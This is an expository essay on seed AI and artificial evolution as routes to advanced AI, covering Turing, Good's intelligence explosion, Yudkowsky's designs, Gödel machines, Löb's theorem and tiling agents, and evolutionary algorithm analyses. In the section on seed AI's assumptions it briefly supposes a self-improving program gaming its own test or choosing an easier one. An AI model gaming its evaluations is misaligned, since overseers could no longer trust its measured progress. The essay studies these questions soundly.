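# Seed AI and artificial evolution as routes to advanced artificial intelligence

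## The two proposals and what it means to resemble a human mind

Seed AI and artificial evolution are two proposed routes to advanced artificial intelligence. In both, people build a starting point and a process for changing it, rather than design a full intelligence by hand. A seed AI is a program of modest ability built to improve its own design, including the parts that do the improving. Artificial evolution is a search that copies candidate programs or networks with variation, scores them, and keeps some as parents of the next generation. Both ideas date from the first decades of electronic computing. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) recounts that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which many regard as the start of AI as a field, listed machines that "improve themselves" among its goals for that summer.

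### How each route would work

Suppose a seed AI draws up timetables by trying out arrangements, and has a module that reads the program's source code, proposes edits and tests them. The module finds that the timetabling code keeps re-examining arrangements it has already ruled out, and adds a table to record them, which makes the program run twice as fast. So far this is ordinary optimisation. The module then checks its record of failed edits, finds that most failed for the same reason, and rewrites its own rule for proposing edits. It now finds improvements sooner, including improvements to itself. This process, in which a system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at finding the next ones, is called recursive self-improvement.

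Artificial evolution could, for example, start with a hundred small neural networks, each steering a simulated four-legged robot. The first networks are random, and nearly all the robots fall over, though one drags itself half a metre. A fitness function, the rule that scores the candidates, measures how far each robot gets in ten seconds. The computer keeps the ten best networks, makes ten copies of each with small random changes, and runs the test again. After enough generations, some of the robots may walk, although nobody has written down how to walk and the procedure contains no theory of walking. People hope to reach advanced AI this way because natural evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection.

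Both routes search through possible designs, and there are far too many to check one at a time. In Bostrom's example from theorem proving, a program with one inference rule and five axioms can check all 3,125 candidates for a five-line proof, but a fifty-line proof has about 8.9 × 10³⁴ candidates, too many for any supercomputer to check. A search for a mind must therefore concentrate on promising candidates. A seed AI would do this by using its understanding of its own code, whereas evolution produces new candidates from those that have already scored well.

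The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, described a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or can build new infrastructure quickly, for which he had nanotechnology in mind. He was replying to Rob Harris, who had compared seed AI to the evolution of life. In Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Re: seed AI*, Harris explains that he had thought the term was a fashionable name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, so people were confusing the two routes almost from the start.

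Harris also asked, fairly, how anyone would make a program "understand" its code, and Yudkowsky pointed him to a design document. The entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a discussion site much influenced by Yudkowsky's ideas, allows the program to start with minimal intelligence, but such a program can hardly understand its own source code. Anyone who wants to build a seed AI has to say how much understanding the program starts with and who supplies it.

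### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing set out an early version of the plan in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper introduced his imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by typed questions alone. Turing guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and reckoned that sixty programmers working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away, so he wanted a faster method.

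Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain resembles a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that something like it would be easy to program. If much of what a child can do depends on elaborate inborn machinery, the designer must do the work that Turing left to education.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He thought it would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because an experimenter who has traced a weakness to its cause can pick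 a change likely to fix it. In the robot example, a computer judges the results and the changes are random, whereas in Turing's version a person judges the results and chooses the changes with some insight, which puts it partway towards deliberate design.

Turing also hinted at seed AI in the paper. He wrote that a machine can be "its own subject matter", meaning that it can help write its own programs, predict the effects of changes to its structure, and modify its programs after observing the results of its behaviour. He thought these things would be possible in the near future.

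Turing pointed out that if rewards and punishments are the only channel between teacher and pupil, the information that gets through cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted other channels as well, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. A fitness function is a similarly narrow channel. It records that one robot went further than another, but not why, which is one reason to expect artificial evolution to need a great many trials.

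Turing also remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Similarly, the builders of a successful seed AI or the owners of a successful evolutionary search could know very well what their system does but have little idea how it does it.

Turing presented this only as a proposal. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

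### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made the argument that makes self-improvement seem so powerful. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the standard version of the argument, which Bostrom quotes. Its premises and conclusion are roughly as follows.

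1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The machines it designs could do the same in their turn.
5. Once there is one ultraintelligent machine, then, an intelligence explosion follows and human intelligence falls far behind.

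Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

He left unstated the premise that the new machines could in turn design better ones. The step before it also has a gap, because a machine that is better than people at design may not be able to design a machine better than itself. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it should be able to improve on their design, provided that a better one exists, because it is a better designer than they are. But if artificial evolution produced the machine, it might surpass every human engineer and still be unable to improve on the result of a search that no engineer understood.

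The word "explosion" also implies more than continued improvement. Good's premises do not specify how large each gain is or how long it takes, so a series of ever smaller gains would satisfy them too. His argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. Surpassing everyone at designing machines would be enough, but even that is well above the modest ability with which a seed AI begins. Good's argument does not address whether a program can improve itself that far.

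*Technological Singularity*, an essay by Vernor Vinge, quotes Good as saying that it was more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. They did not, which is evidence that Good underestimated the difficulty of building one. This does not weaken his argument, which concerns what would happen after such a machine was built.

Good expected the first such machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and he thought its makers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, to design it. He said man would probably build it "in his own image". He declined to guess the principles of later machines, which machines themselves would design. On his account, any likeness to us may be limited to the first generation.

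### How both routes differ from ordinary training

Present-day AI systems get most of their abilities from the training of neural networks, which is neither of the two routes, although it is also a process that people start and then leave to run. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. A training procedure runs the network on an example, measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Repeating these steps many times changes the weights but not the procedure, which stays as the engineers wrote it.

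Turing asked how a machine that follows fixed rules can change its rules by learning. He answered that learning changes only the "less pretentious" rules and leaves the others in place, and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. Ordinary training is like passing new laws under a constitution that those laws cannot amend. A seed AI could also amend the constitution, because its method of improvement is part of the design it can rewrite.

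Ordinary training adjusts a single network by calculating which way to move each weight, while artificial evolution compares many candidates and needs only their scores. Evolution can therefore also work on things for which no such direction is available, such as the text of a program or the wiring plan of a network. The two methods combine easily, with evolution setting the wiring and training setting the weights, much as an animal inherits a brain and then learns with it.

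People who try these ideas on current systems use two further terms, "language model" and "scaffold". A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and often trained further to carry out tasks. A scaffold is the ordinary code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. In a programming assistant, for example, the scaffold passes a bug report to the language model, runs the code it produces, returns the error messages and stores notes for the next attempt. Such a system can improve part of its own design by rewriting its scaffold, while the weights of the language model, which supplies the ideas, stay the same. This falls short of a full seed AI, though how far short depends on how much of the system's ability comes from the scaffold.

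### Three levels of resemblance

A system produced by either route could resemble a human mind in one respect and be quite unlike it in another, so it helps to separate three levels.

Behavioural resemblance means having abilities and outward behaviour like a human's, whatever the mechanism. Turing's imitation game tests for resemblance at this level. Good (1962) wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that Turing defined thinking, for his purposes, as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter in a manner resembling a human being. Turing also gave an example of machines that behave alike but work differently. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer, which works in discrete steps, cannot predict those answers, but it can pass for the analyser. When asked for π, it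 picks at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 a little more than half the time, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell which machine had replied.

Architectural resemblance means having the same main parts as a human mind, such as working memory, attention or emotion, related in similar ways. Fine-grained resemblance is more demanding and means matching a human mind's causal organisation (the pattern in which some internal states cause others) at the level of detail that determines all its behavioural capacities.

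Chess illustrates the difference between the three kinds of resemblance. Suppose a grandmaster and a conventional chess program choose the same move. The program examined millions of positions, while the grandmaster recognised a familiar pattern, considered a few continuations and felt uneasy about one of them. Their behaviour matches as far as the move goes, but their architecture differs. Bostrom observes that surprisingly simple programs turned out to be enough for chess. Now suppose another program has a small working memory, an attention mechanism that selects a handful of moves to consider, and an alarm signal that works somewhat like unease. Its architecture is closer to the grandmaster's, but it may still lack most of the grandmaster's habits, and it will not play worse after a bad night's sleep. A system that matched the grandmaster in fine grain would have those dispositions too,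 and all the grandmaster's other abilities, at the board and away from it.

Whole brain emulation, a proposed technology, aims directly at this last kind of match. It would involve scanning a particular brain and running a model of it on a computer, in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain does. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, quoted in the article *Can software suffer?* (2014), describes it as copying the functional structure of biological nervous systems into software. A working emulation would resemble a human mind because its makers had copied one. Seed AI and artificial evolution involve no such copying, so any resemblance in their products would need another explanation.

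Given a similar body and surroundings, a system that matches a human mind in fine detail will also match it at the other two levels, but a match at a coarser level doesn't guarantee a match at the others. Different mechanisms can produce similar answers, as with the differential analyser, and a child and an adult perform very differently despite having the same main mental parts. A claim that advanced AI will resemble us may therefore be true at one level and false at another, and which level matters depends on the purpose. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do an accountant's work needs to look only at its behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether it will lose track when it has too much to hold in mind needs to know about its architecture.

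It is harder to judge whether such systems would have experiences. Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI needs self-awareness, by which he meant the ability to model itself rather than qualia (the felt qualities of experience). Turing likewise noted that his definitions of reward and punishment for a child machine do not presuppose feelings. So even if a system modelled itself accurately and learned from punishment, that would not settle whether it had experiences. People ascribe feelings to one another partly because they are built alike, and this reason weakens the further a machine departs from human organisation. The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley claim that neither route is likely to mirror humans. Their claim therefore concerns what anyone could know about such a system's experiences as well as how it would work. Seed AI and artificial evolution both raise the questions of whether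 the route could work and what kind of mind it would produce.

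## The case for seed AI

Building a seed AI would mostly mean building a mind. In a mailing-list message of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making that intelligence self-improving, and 10% into making it "Friendly", his word for an AI that is benevolent towards people. He had described a seed AI design in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) is mostly about what a general intelligence consists of, and only its final part covers self-improvement.

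### Five levels of a mind

Yudkowsky divided the mind into five levels, each built on the one below. The lowest level is code, which corresponds to neurons and their circuits in people. The next is sensory modalities, such as sight and hearing, which programmers could write directly. The human visual cortex detects edges, shading and motion but has no built-in knowledge of butterflies. That knowledge belongs to the third level, concepts, which a mind abstracts from experience, stores and reuses. Thoughts, the fourth level, are one-off structures built from concepts, much as sentences are built from words, and they create or change a mental image. Deliberation, the top level, consists of sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design.

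He asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He himself pictured a glass pyramid with smoothed edges in less than a second. To do this, his mind had to take the shape from "triangle" and ignore its colour, turn a flat figure into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts. He argued that a program cannot do this if its "light bulb" is only a token linked to other tokens, as in many early AI programs. He compared their programmers to a team that does not know how addition works and stores the answer to every sum. For 32-bit numbers, the team's table would need about eighteen billion billion entries, while a circuit that works on the digits needs no table.

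The levels also matter for self-improvement, because a program can improve only what it can represent and manipulate. If programmers supply a concept in a form the program cannot alter, the program cannot improve it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the program to form its own concepts as early as possible.

The five levels are a hypothesis. He based them on psychology and the failures of earlier programs rather than on a working system. Language models have since gained many abilities by training on text, without anyone specifying their concepts, so a builder evidently does not have to follow his plan level by level. His argument about the advantages of self-editing doesn't depend on that plan.

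### Why editing its own code should help

Yudkowsky described evolution as design by trial and error, without intelligence. It cannot coordinate changes that help only in combination, which programmers do routinely. For example, the genetic code uses 64 codons (triplets of DNA bases) to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so it has codons to spare. Evolution has not reassigned one to a new amino acid, because doing so would ruin almost everything built on the present code unless millions of other changes happened at the same time.

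Deliberation also came last in human evolution, so the older parts of the brain have had little time to adapt to it. A seed AI would already be able to deliberate, however feebly, while its parts were being developed, so it could help design them.

People can think about their thoughts but cannot inspect or change individual neurons. A seed AI could inspect its own code, and *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposes giving it a sense for code, intended as an exact analogue of the visual cortex. The codic cortex would pick out small features of code and then larger ones, as vision proceeds from edges to objects. It would leave the choice of goals and designs to higher levels. Yudkowsky likened a human programmer to a painter who has no visual cortex and draws one pixel at a time. With a sense for code, a program might overtake people at programming well before it matched their general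 abilities.

Yudkowsky also expected hardware to help. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a chip executes billions of sequential steps in that time. Our ancestors' prefrontal capacity, relative to other primates, grew about sixfold over five million years, while computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows that much in 3.9 years. A successful project could also buy more machines. He presented these as advantages that minds in general could have over human ones, and warned that a real AI might not inherit the familiar strengths of computers, such as freedom from distraction.

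Human culture already improves itself in a weaker sense. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed much the same. A seed AI's improvements would also raise the intelligence of whatever makes the improvements. Yudkowsky cautioned that the exponential growth of culture is no evidence that a seed AI would grow exponentially in its early stages, because culture began growing with a powerful intelligence behind it, while a seed AI begins with a weak one.

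### What the first program must be able to do

*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set two initial goals for the project: getting the parts to work in isolation, and then getting them to produce one "choreographed" thought together. The programmers would arrange every step of that thought beforehand. Self-improvement would come much later. A weak program can understand only small pieces of itself, so it would begin by tuning components for which the programmers supply a clear measure of success.

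He described how its understanding of code might grow from there. At first the program works like an optimising compiler, turning code into faster code that follows the same algorithm. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) illustrates how little this yields when such a program optimises its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

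Later the program recognises that two pieces of code serve the same purpose by different means. Later still it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, with the algorithm responsible, which lets it invent and test new algorithms. In the last of these stages it understands intelligence as the product of the whole system and can add a process of its own to that system. Even then, its inventions are not necessarily better than what the programmers would have written.

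Yudkowsky thought that a program would never get beyond the compiler stage unless it started with considerable intelligence. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI." The seed's ability is therefore modest only in comparison with a human's.

### The Gödel machine

Yudkowsky's program would choose its changes by judgment. But in *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how formal statements can refer to themselves. One of his examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour, searches for hidden fuel depots and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives.

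1. The initial program has two parts. One deals with the world by any available method, however crude, which here means driving around and looking for fuel. The other searches for proofs.
2. A utility function defines success. In the standard version it is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)], where r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step and E is the expected value, given the machine's present state and what it knows of the environment.
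3. A set of axioms describes how the hardware changes from step to step, what each operation costs, how the environment may behave, the rules of arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and the initial program itself. Including the program in its own description is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
4. The proof searcher runs many short programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of the time according to a probability fixed in advance. These programs can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's software.
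5. The machine switches to the candidate only if it has proved that u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t), where t is a moment slightly in the future. Not switching means running the old program, which goes on searching. After the switch, the new program may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent, by which he meant that switching has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The value of waiting already includes whatever the old program might find and install later. If waiting were worth more, the machine could not prove that switching is better from consistent axioms that correctly describe it. An ordinary step-by-step search can accept a small gain that closes off a larger one, but a Gödel machine must first prove that taking the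 small gain now is still the better choice.

Optimality here is relative to the axioms, utility function and proof searcher that the builders supplied. If the axioms describe the world incorrectly, a valid proof can still lead to a harmful rewrite.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Some proofs should be easy. A machine with a long life ahead can show that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more time than the change takes, without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of leaving the code alone. But any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and the machine must pass over improvements whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replied that people cannot do much either where no proof exists. That reply is too hasty, because engineers constantly adopt unproved improvements after trying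 them out.

The theorem also places no useful limit on how long the search takes. Schmidhuber showed separately that if some proof-generating program would find a proof in f steps, his searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f steps. The constant is 1 divided by the probability assigned to that program. For a program of fifty instructions, each chosen from ten equally likely options, the constant is 10⁵⁰. He pointed out that the machine can install a faster searcher after proving that the change is worthwhile, which earlier methods with fixed searchers could not do. However, the original, slow searcher still has to find the first such proof. Yampolskiy classes Gödel machines as variants of brute-force search, which he considers optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

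The machine may change even its utility function, provided that the change scores better by the old one. A rule like this bears on a requirement in the Alignment Forum's entry on seed AI, which is that the program must keep its original goals as it rewrites itself. (The Alignment Forum is a discussion site for research on AI safety.)

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber noted that the proof justifying a rewrite must cover all the later rewrites it makes possible. He considered this a strength, because one proof then covers every level of self-modification. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 makes such proofs hard to obtain.

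Let T be a formal system and let □X mean "T proves X". By Löb's theorem, if T proves □X → X, then T proves X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) specifies that the theorem applies when T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore prove that its proof of a statement would be correct only when it can already prove the statement.

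*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three properties of provability that the derivation needs. First, if T proves X, it also proves □X. Second, T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Third, T proves □X → □□X. The derivation also uses a sentence that refers to its own provability.

1. Suppose that T proves □X → X.
2. Construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → X.
3. From this equivalence and the first two properties, T proves □L → (□□L → □X).
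4. By the third property T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □X.
5. Combined with the supposition, this means that T proves □L → X.
6. That formula is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore □L.
7. From steps 5 and 6, T proves X.

Suppose an agent acts only when T proves the action safe, and it considers building a smarter successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, since a successor that predictable would be of little use. It must therefore prove in general that any action T proves safe is safe. But by Löb's theorem, if T proves this for a particular action, T also proves that the action is safe. With a general proof, T would therefore prove every action safe, including dangerous ones. If T is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no such general proof exists.

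The agent could still approve a successor with weaker axioms, if its own are strong enough to prove those sound. That successor would in turn need a weaker one, so reasoning power would decline with each generation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presents the problem as such a chain, in which each agent must prove that creating the next will achieve the goal. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds the same difficulty in a machine that modifies its own source code, because the machine cannot affirm even the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change.

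Löb's theorem still allows a machine to prove some rewrites correct. For example, a machine can verify a faster sorting routine by tracing exactly what the routine does. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the new program is itself a reasoner whose conclusions the old program must accept in advance. A seed AI needs rewrites of this kind to become better at improving itself.

### Replies to the obstacle

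Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied the problem under the name of tiling agents. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent tiles when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions in which an agent approves successors as strong as itself, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. They also formulated the Vingean principle, which requires an earlier agent to trust a later one on general grounds, without predicting its actions.

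An easier approach is to let the successor think but not act, so that the original agent judges each action itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that this could mean forbidding a self-modifying machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* similarly favours research that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. Either arrangement might produce a powerful system, but it gives up the defining aim of a seed AI, which is to improve the parts that do the improving.

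Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several logics of knowledge and belief widely used in game theory and computer science become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself. It proposes two replacements meant to avoid Löb's theorem while remaining reasonable models of human-like belief.

Another reply is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that considers its successor's conclusions 99% reliable has not accepted the premise the derivation starts from. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that revises its estimates as new arguments come in. If it learned that a good argument for some claim exists, it could change its estimate without seeing the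 argument. This kind of self-trust seems plausible but is unproved.

Even if an agent escapes the theorem, it may not keep its goals, and Armstrong gave no reason to expect that it would. Demski and colleagues sketch first results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. If the agent chooses its whole policy at once, and its success depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without modifications behaves identically. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one choice and has no later self to trust.

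An agent that decides one action at a time can trap itself in a poor choice. Suppose it presses a button on two occasions, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too, earning $5 instead of $10. The researchers can exclude such traps only by an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Their model also leaves out faster thinking, the main gain a seed AI would seek, because it assumes that agents find the best choice without using any computing resources.

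The reply closest to ordinary engineering is to replace proof with testing. Yampolskiy describes a second approach to self-improvement, in which a system with some scientific competence designs its replacement and tries it out. He cites Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who consider experiment the only tractable method. Schmidhuber's earlier "success-story algorithm" worked this way, undoing at intervals the self-modifications that had not sped up its intake of reward. The later Darwin Gödel Machine also uses tests instead of proofs.

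Testing lets a program adopt improvements it could never prove beneficial, but tests only sample the program's behavior. Schmidhuber points out that fully testing how a program behaves over a lifetime takes a lifetime. A rewrite could do well on a thousand tasks and still damage the program's ability to make its next improvement, and a short test may not reveal the damage. Human software developers are in no better position, but a program that relies on tests gives up the guarantee that made the Gödel machine attractive.

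### What seed AI assumes

Whether the program relies on proof or tests, the case for seed AI assumes that a small enough seed exists, that the program can understand its own design and recognise improvements, and that gains lead to further gains.

A seed is small enough if people can build it without first solving most of the problem by hand. Yudkowsky noted that about 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to specify a being that reasons. He also argued that if people can build an AI of roughly human ability, it would be chauvinism to deny that the AI could learn to improve its own code as they had. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, saw a gap in such arguments, because being able to build one's equal does not imply being able to improve without limit. He asked whether unlimited self-improvement becomes possible above some threshold of intelligence.

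Hall took seriously the doubts about unlimited self-improvement, a hope that critics had named the "bootstrap fallacy". Learning programs built over half a century had stopped improving. Chimpanzees learn but will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and fast learning also seems to require built-in biases, which limit what a system can learn. But the example of the scientific community persuaded him, because it keeps learning beyond the limits of any member and human-level machines could emulate it. He suspected that the average person falls just below the threshold for unlimited self-improvement. However, scientists have made this progress with unchanged brains, so their example supports unlimited learning better than unlimited redesign. And if the threshold lies at the level of a research community, people would have to build something very capable before self-improvement took over.

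A seed AI must understand its own design, which is harder for some systems than for others. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement, neural networks are likely to have more difficulty improving themselves than systems designed for the purpose. Language models can now rewrite their own scaffolds, as *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) describes, but nobody has documented the purpose of their weights. Yudkowsky intended seed AI to be able to trace its own design from the purpose of a process down to the lines of code that carry it out.

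Improvements are easy to recognise when the aim is to make a program faster without changing its output. Yampolskiy notes that general intelligence is harder to measure, because a change that helps in one area may do harm in another, and he suggests something like an IQ test for machines. A program that tries to raise its test score may get better only at the test, and if it can also choose the test, it may choose an easier one.

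The last assumption, that gains lead to further gains, has long been in dispute. Yudkowsky pointed out that a program which has improved only a few small components is likely to produce only small secondary effects. For progress to continue without the programmers, each set of improvements must make the program clever enough to find the next set before it runs out of things to improve.

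## The case for artificial evolution

In artificial evolution, neither the candidates nor the procedure that breeds them needs to understand anything, unlike a seed AI, which has to understand its own design. The case for artificial evolution depends on how much a procedure without understanding can find.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is any program that searches by variation and selection. Someone who wants to use one goes through these steps.

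1. Choose a representation, a way of writing candidates down so that a computer can copy and alter them. It might be a string of bits, a list of a neural network's weights or the text of a program.
2. Create one or more candidates, usually at random.
3. Score each candidate with the fitness function.
4. Select the parents of the next generation, usually by keeping the high scorers and discarding the rest.
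5. Copy the parents with variation. Mutation changes a copy in random places, and crossover joins parts of two parents.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new candidates, and stop when one of them is good enough or the time runs out.

A standard exercise starts with a random string of 100 bits and aims to turn every bit into a one. The fitness function counts the ones. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) describes this task as arguably the most fundamental benchmark for searches of this kind. The simplest algorithm has one parent, makes one child per trial, and replaces the parent whenever the child scores at least as well.

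Suppose each child differs from its parent in exactly one bit, chosen at random. When k zeros remain, the change flips one of them with probability k/100, so the next improvement takes 100/k trials on average. A random string has about 50 zeros. Adding the waits from k = 50 down to k = 1 gives 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50), or about 450 trials, including 100 for the last zero.

The more usual rule flips each bit independently with probability 1/100, so a child may differ from its parent in several places or in none. This rule is slower here because more than a third of the children are exact copies, and others gain a one but lose another. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) shows that when k zeros remain, the expected gain per trial is at least k/(100e), where e is about 2.718, so the guaranteed rate of progress falls in proportion to k. For a string of n bits, *Towards a More Practice-Aware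 Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the expected number of trials as e·n·ln n − 1.89n plus much smaller terms, or about 1,070 for 100 bits.

Blind guessing would take about 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is some forty trillion years at a billion guesses a second. The gap widens as the string grows, because the evolutionary algorithm's time is only of order n log n for a string of length n, as *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014) confirms. For a string ten times as long, the algorithm needs about sixteen times as many trials, while the number of possible strings rises to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

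If the fitness function alone changes, so that the string of 100 ones scores 1 and every other string scores 0, all incomplete strings tie. The algorithm then accepts every change and moves among them at random. It does somewhat worse than blind guessing because it still wastes over a third of its trials on exact copies. Researchers call this task Needle, and *Optimal Parameter Choices via Precise Black-Box Analysis* (2018) reports that a very early precise analysis covered both it and counting ones.

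An intermediate case divides the string into ten blocks of ten bits and awards a point for each block that consists entirely of ones. The algorithm must complete each block by luck, but a block has only 1,024 possible settings, and the whole search typically takes tens of thousands of trials. The number of trials grows exponentially with block length.

A fitness function can also lead the algorithm away from the best solution. For example, a function might score strings by their number of zeros but give the highest score to the string of 100 ones. The algorithm soon reaches 100 zeros, and can then improve only if a child has all 100 bits flipped, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰⁰.

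All these cases use the same strings, target and procedure. The thousand-trial search succeeds because its fitness function rewards small steps that lead to the target. Without such a path, evolution has no advantage over guessing. Whether evolution can produce a mind therefore depends largely on whether such a path leads to one.

### From finite-state machines to neural networks

In the 1960s, the American engineers Fogel, Owens and Walsh proposed simulated evolution as a way to AI. They evolved finite-state machines in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (1965) and published a book, *Artificial intelligence through simulated evolution*, in 1966. A finite-state machine has a limited number of internal states. For each symbol it reads, a fixed table determines which symbol it produces and which state it enters next. In the 1965 paper, a machine and its mutated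 offspring both process the history observed so far, and the one that scores higher on the given goal becomes the next parent. This is the same loop as in the bit-string example.

The usual task was to predict the next symbol in a sequence, since Fogel considered prediction a prerequisite for intelligent behaviour. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, later used a task from the 1966 book, predicting the repeating sequence 101110011101. They evolved 100 machines for 750 generations. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the initial state, or alter an output or a transition. The best machine's score, averaged over fifty runs, rose towards 100% correct.

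They also let mutation rates evolve. Each component of a machine carried a number that affected how likely it was to change, and these numbers mutated too, so useful parts could gradually become more stable. Improvement seemed faster, though they cautioned that their statistics were inconclusive. This is a small step towards seed AI because the search improves part of its own method, but people still supply the fitness function and the selection rule.

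Fogel and colleagues considered it crucial that offspring behave much like their parents while still offering a wide range of new behaviour. Flipping one bit of a string changes the number of ones by one, but changing one character of a computer program usually breaks it. A poor representation can therefore block a path of small steps that a better one would keep open.

John Holland, who published a book on the subject in 1975, worked with populations of strings modelled on chromosomes. His genetic algorithms relied on crossover as well as mutation, so one child could combine improvements from two parents. People now often use the term "genetic algorithm" loosely for any evolutionary algorithm.

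Neuroevolution applies the method to neural networks. *The Genesys System* describes simulated ants that had to follow a crooked, broken trail across a grid. Either a finite-state machine or a neural network controlled each ant, and after 100 to 200 generations a large part of the population was nearly perfect. Early systems typically evolved only a network's weights, while people designed its wiring. Later ones, such as NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, evolved the wiring too. Neuroevolution is useful when people can score a performance but cannot supply the correct response at each moment, as in a game where they know only who won.

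### The evolutionary argument

People who expect artificial evolution to produce minds point out that natural evolution already has. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI researchers to the pioneers of aviation, who could see from birds, bats and insects that flight was possible. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, then we can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He reasoned that people should be able to do it much faster than evolution did because they have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacked.

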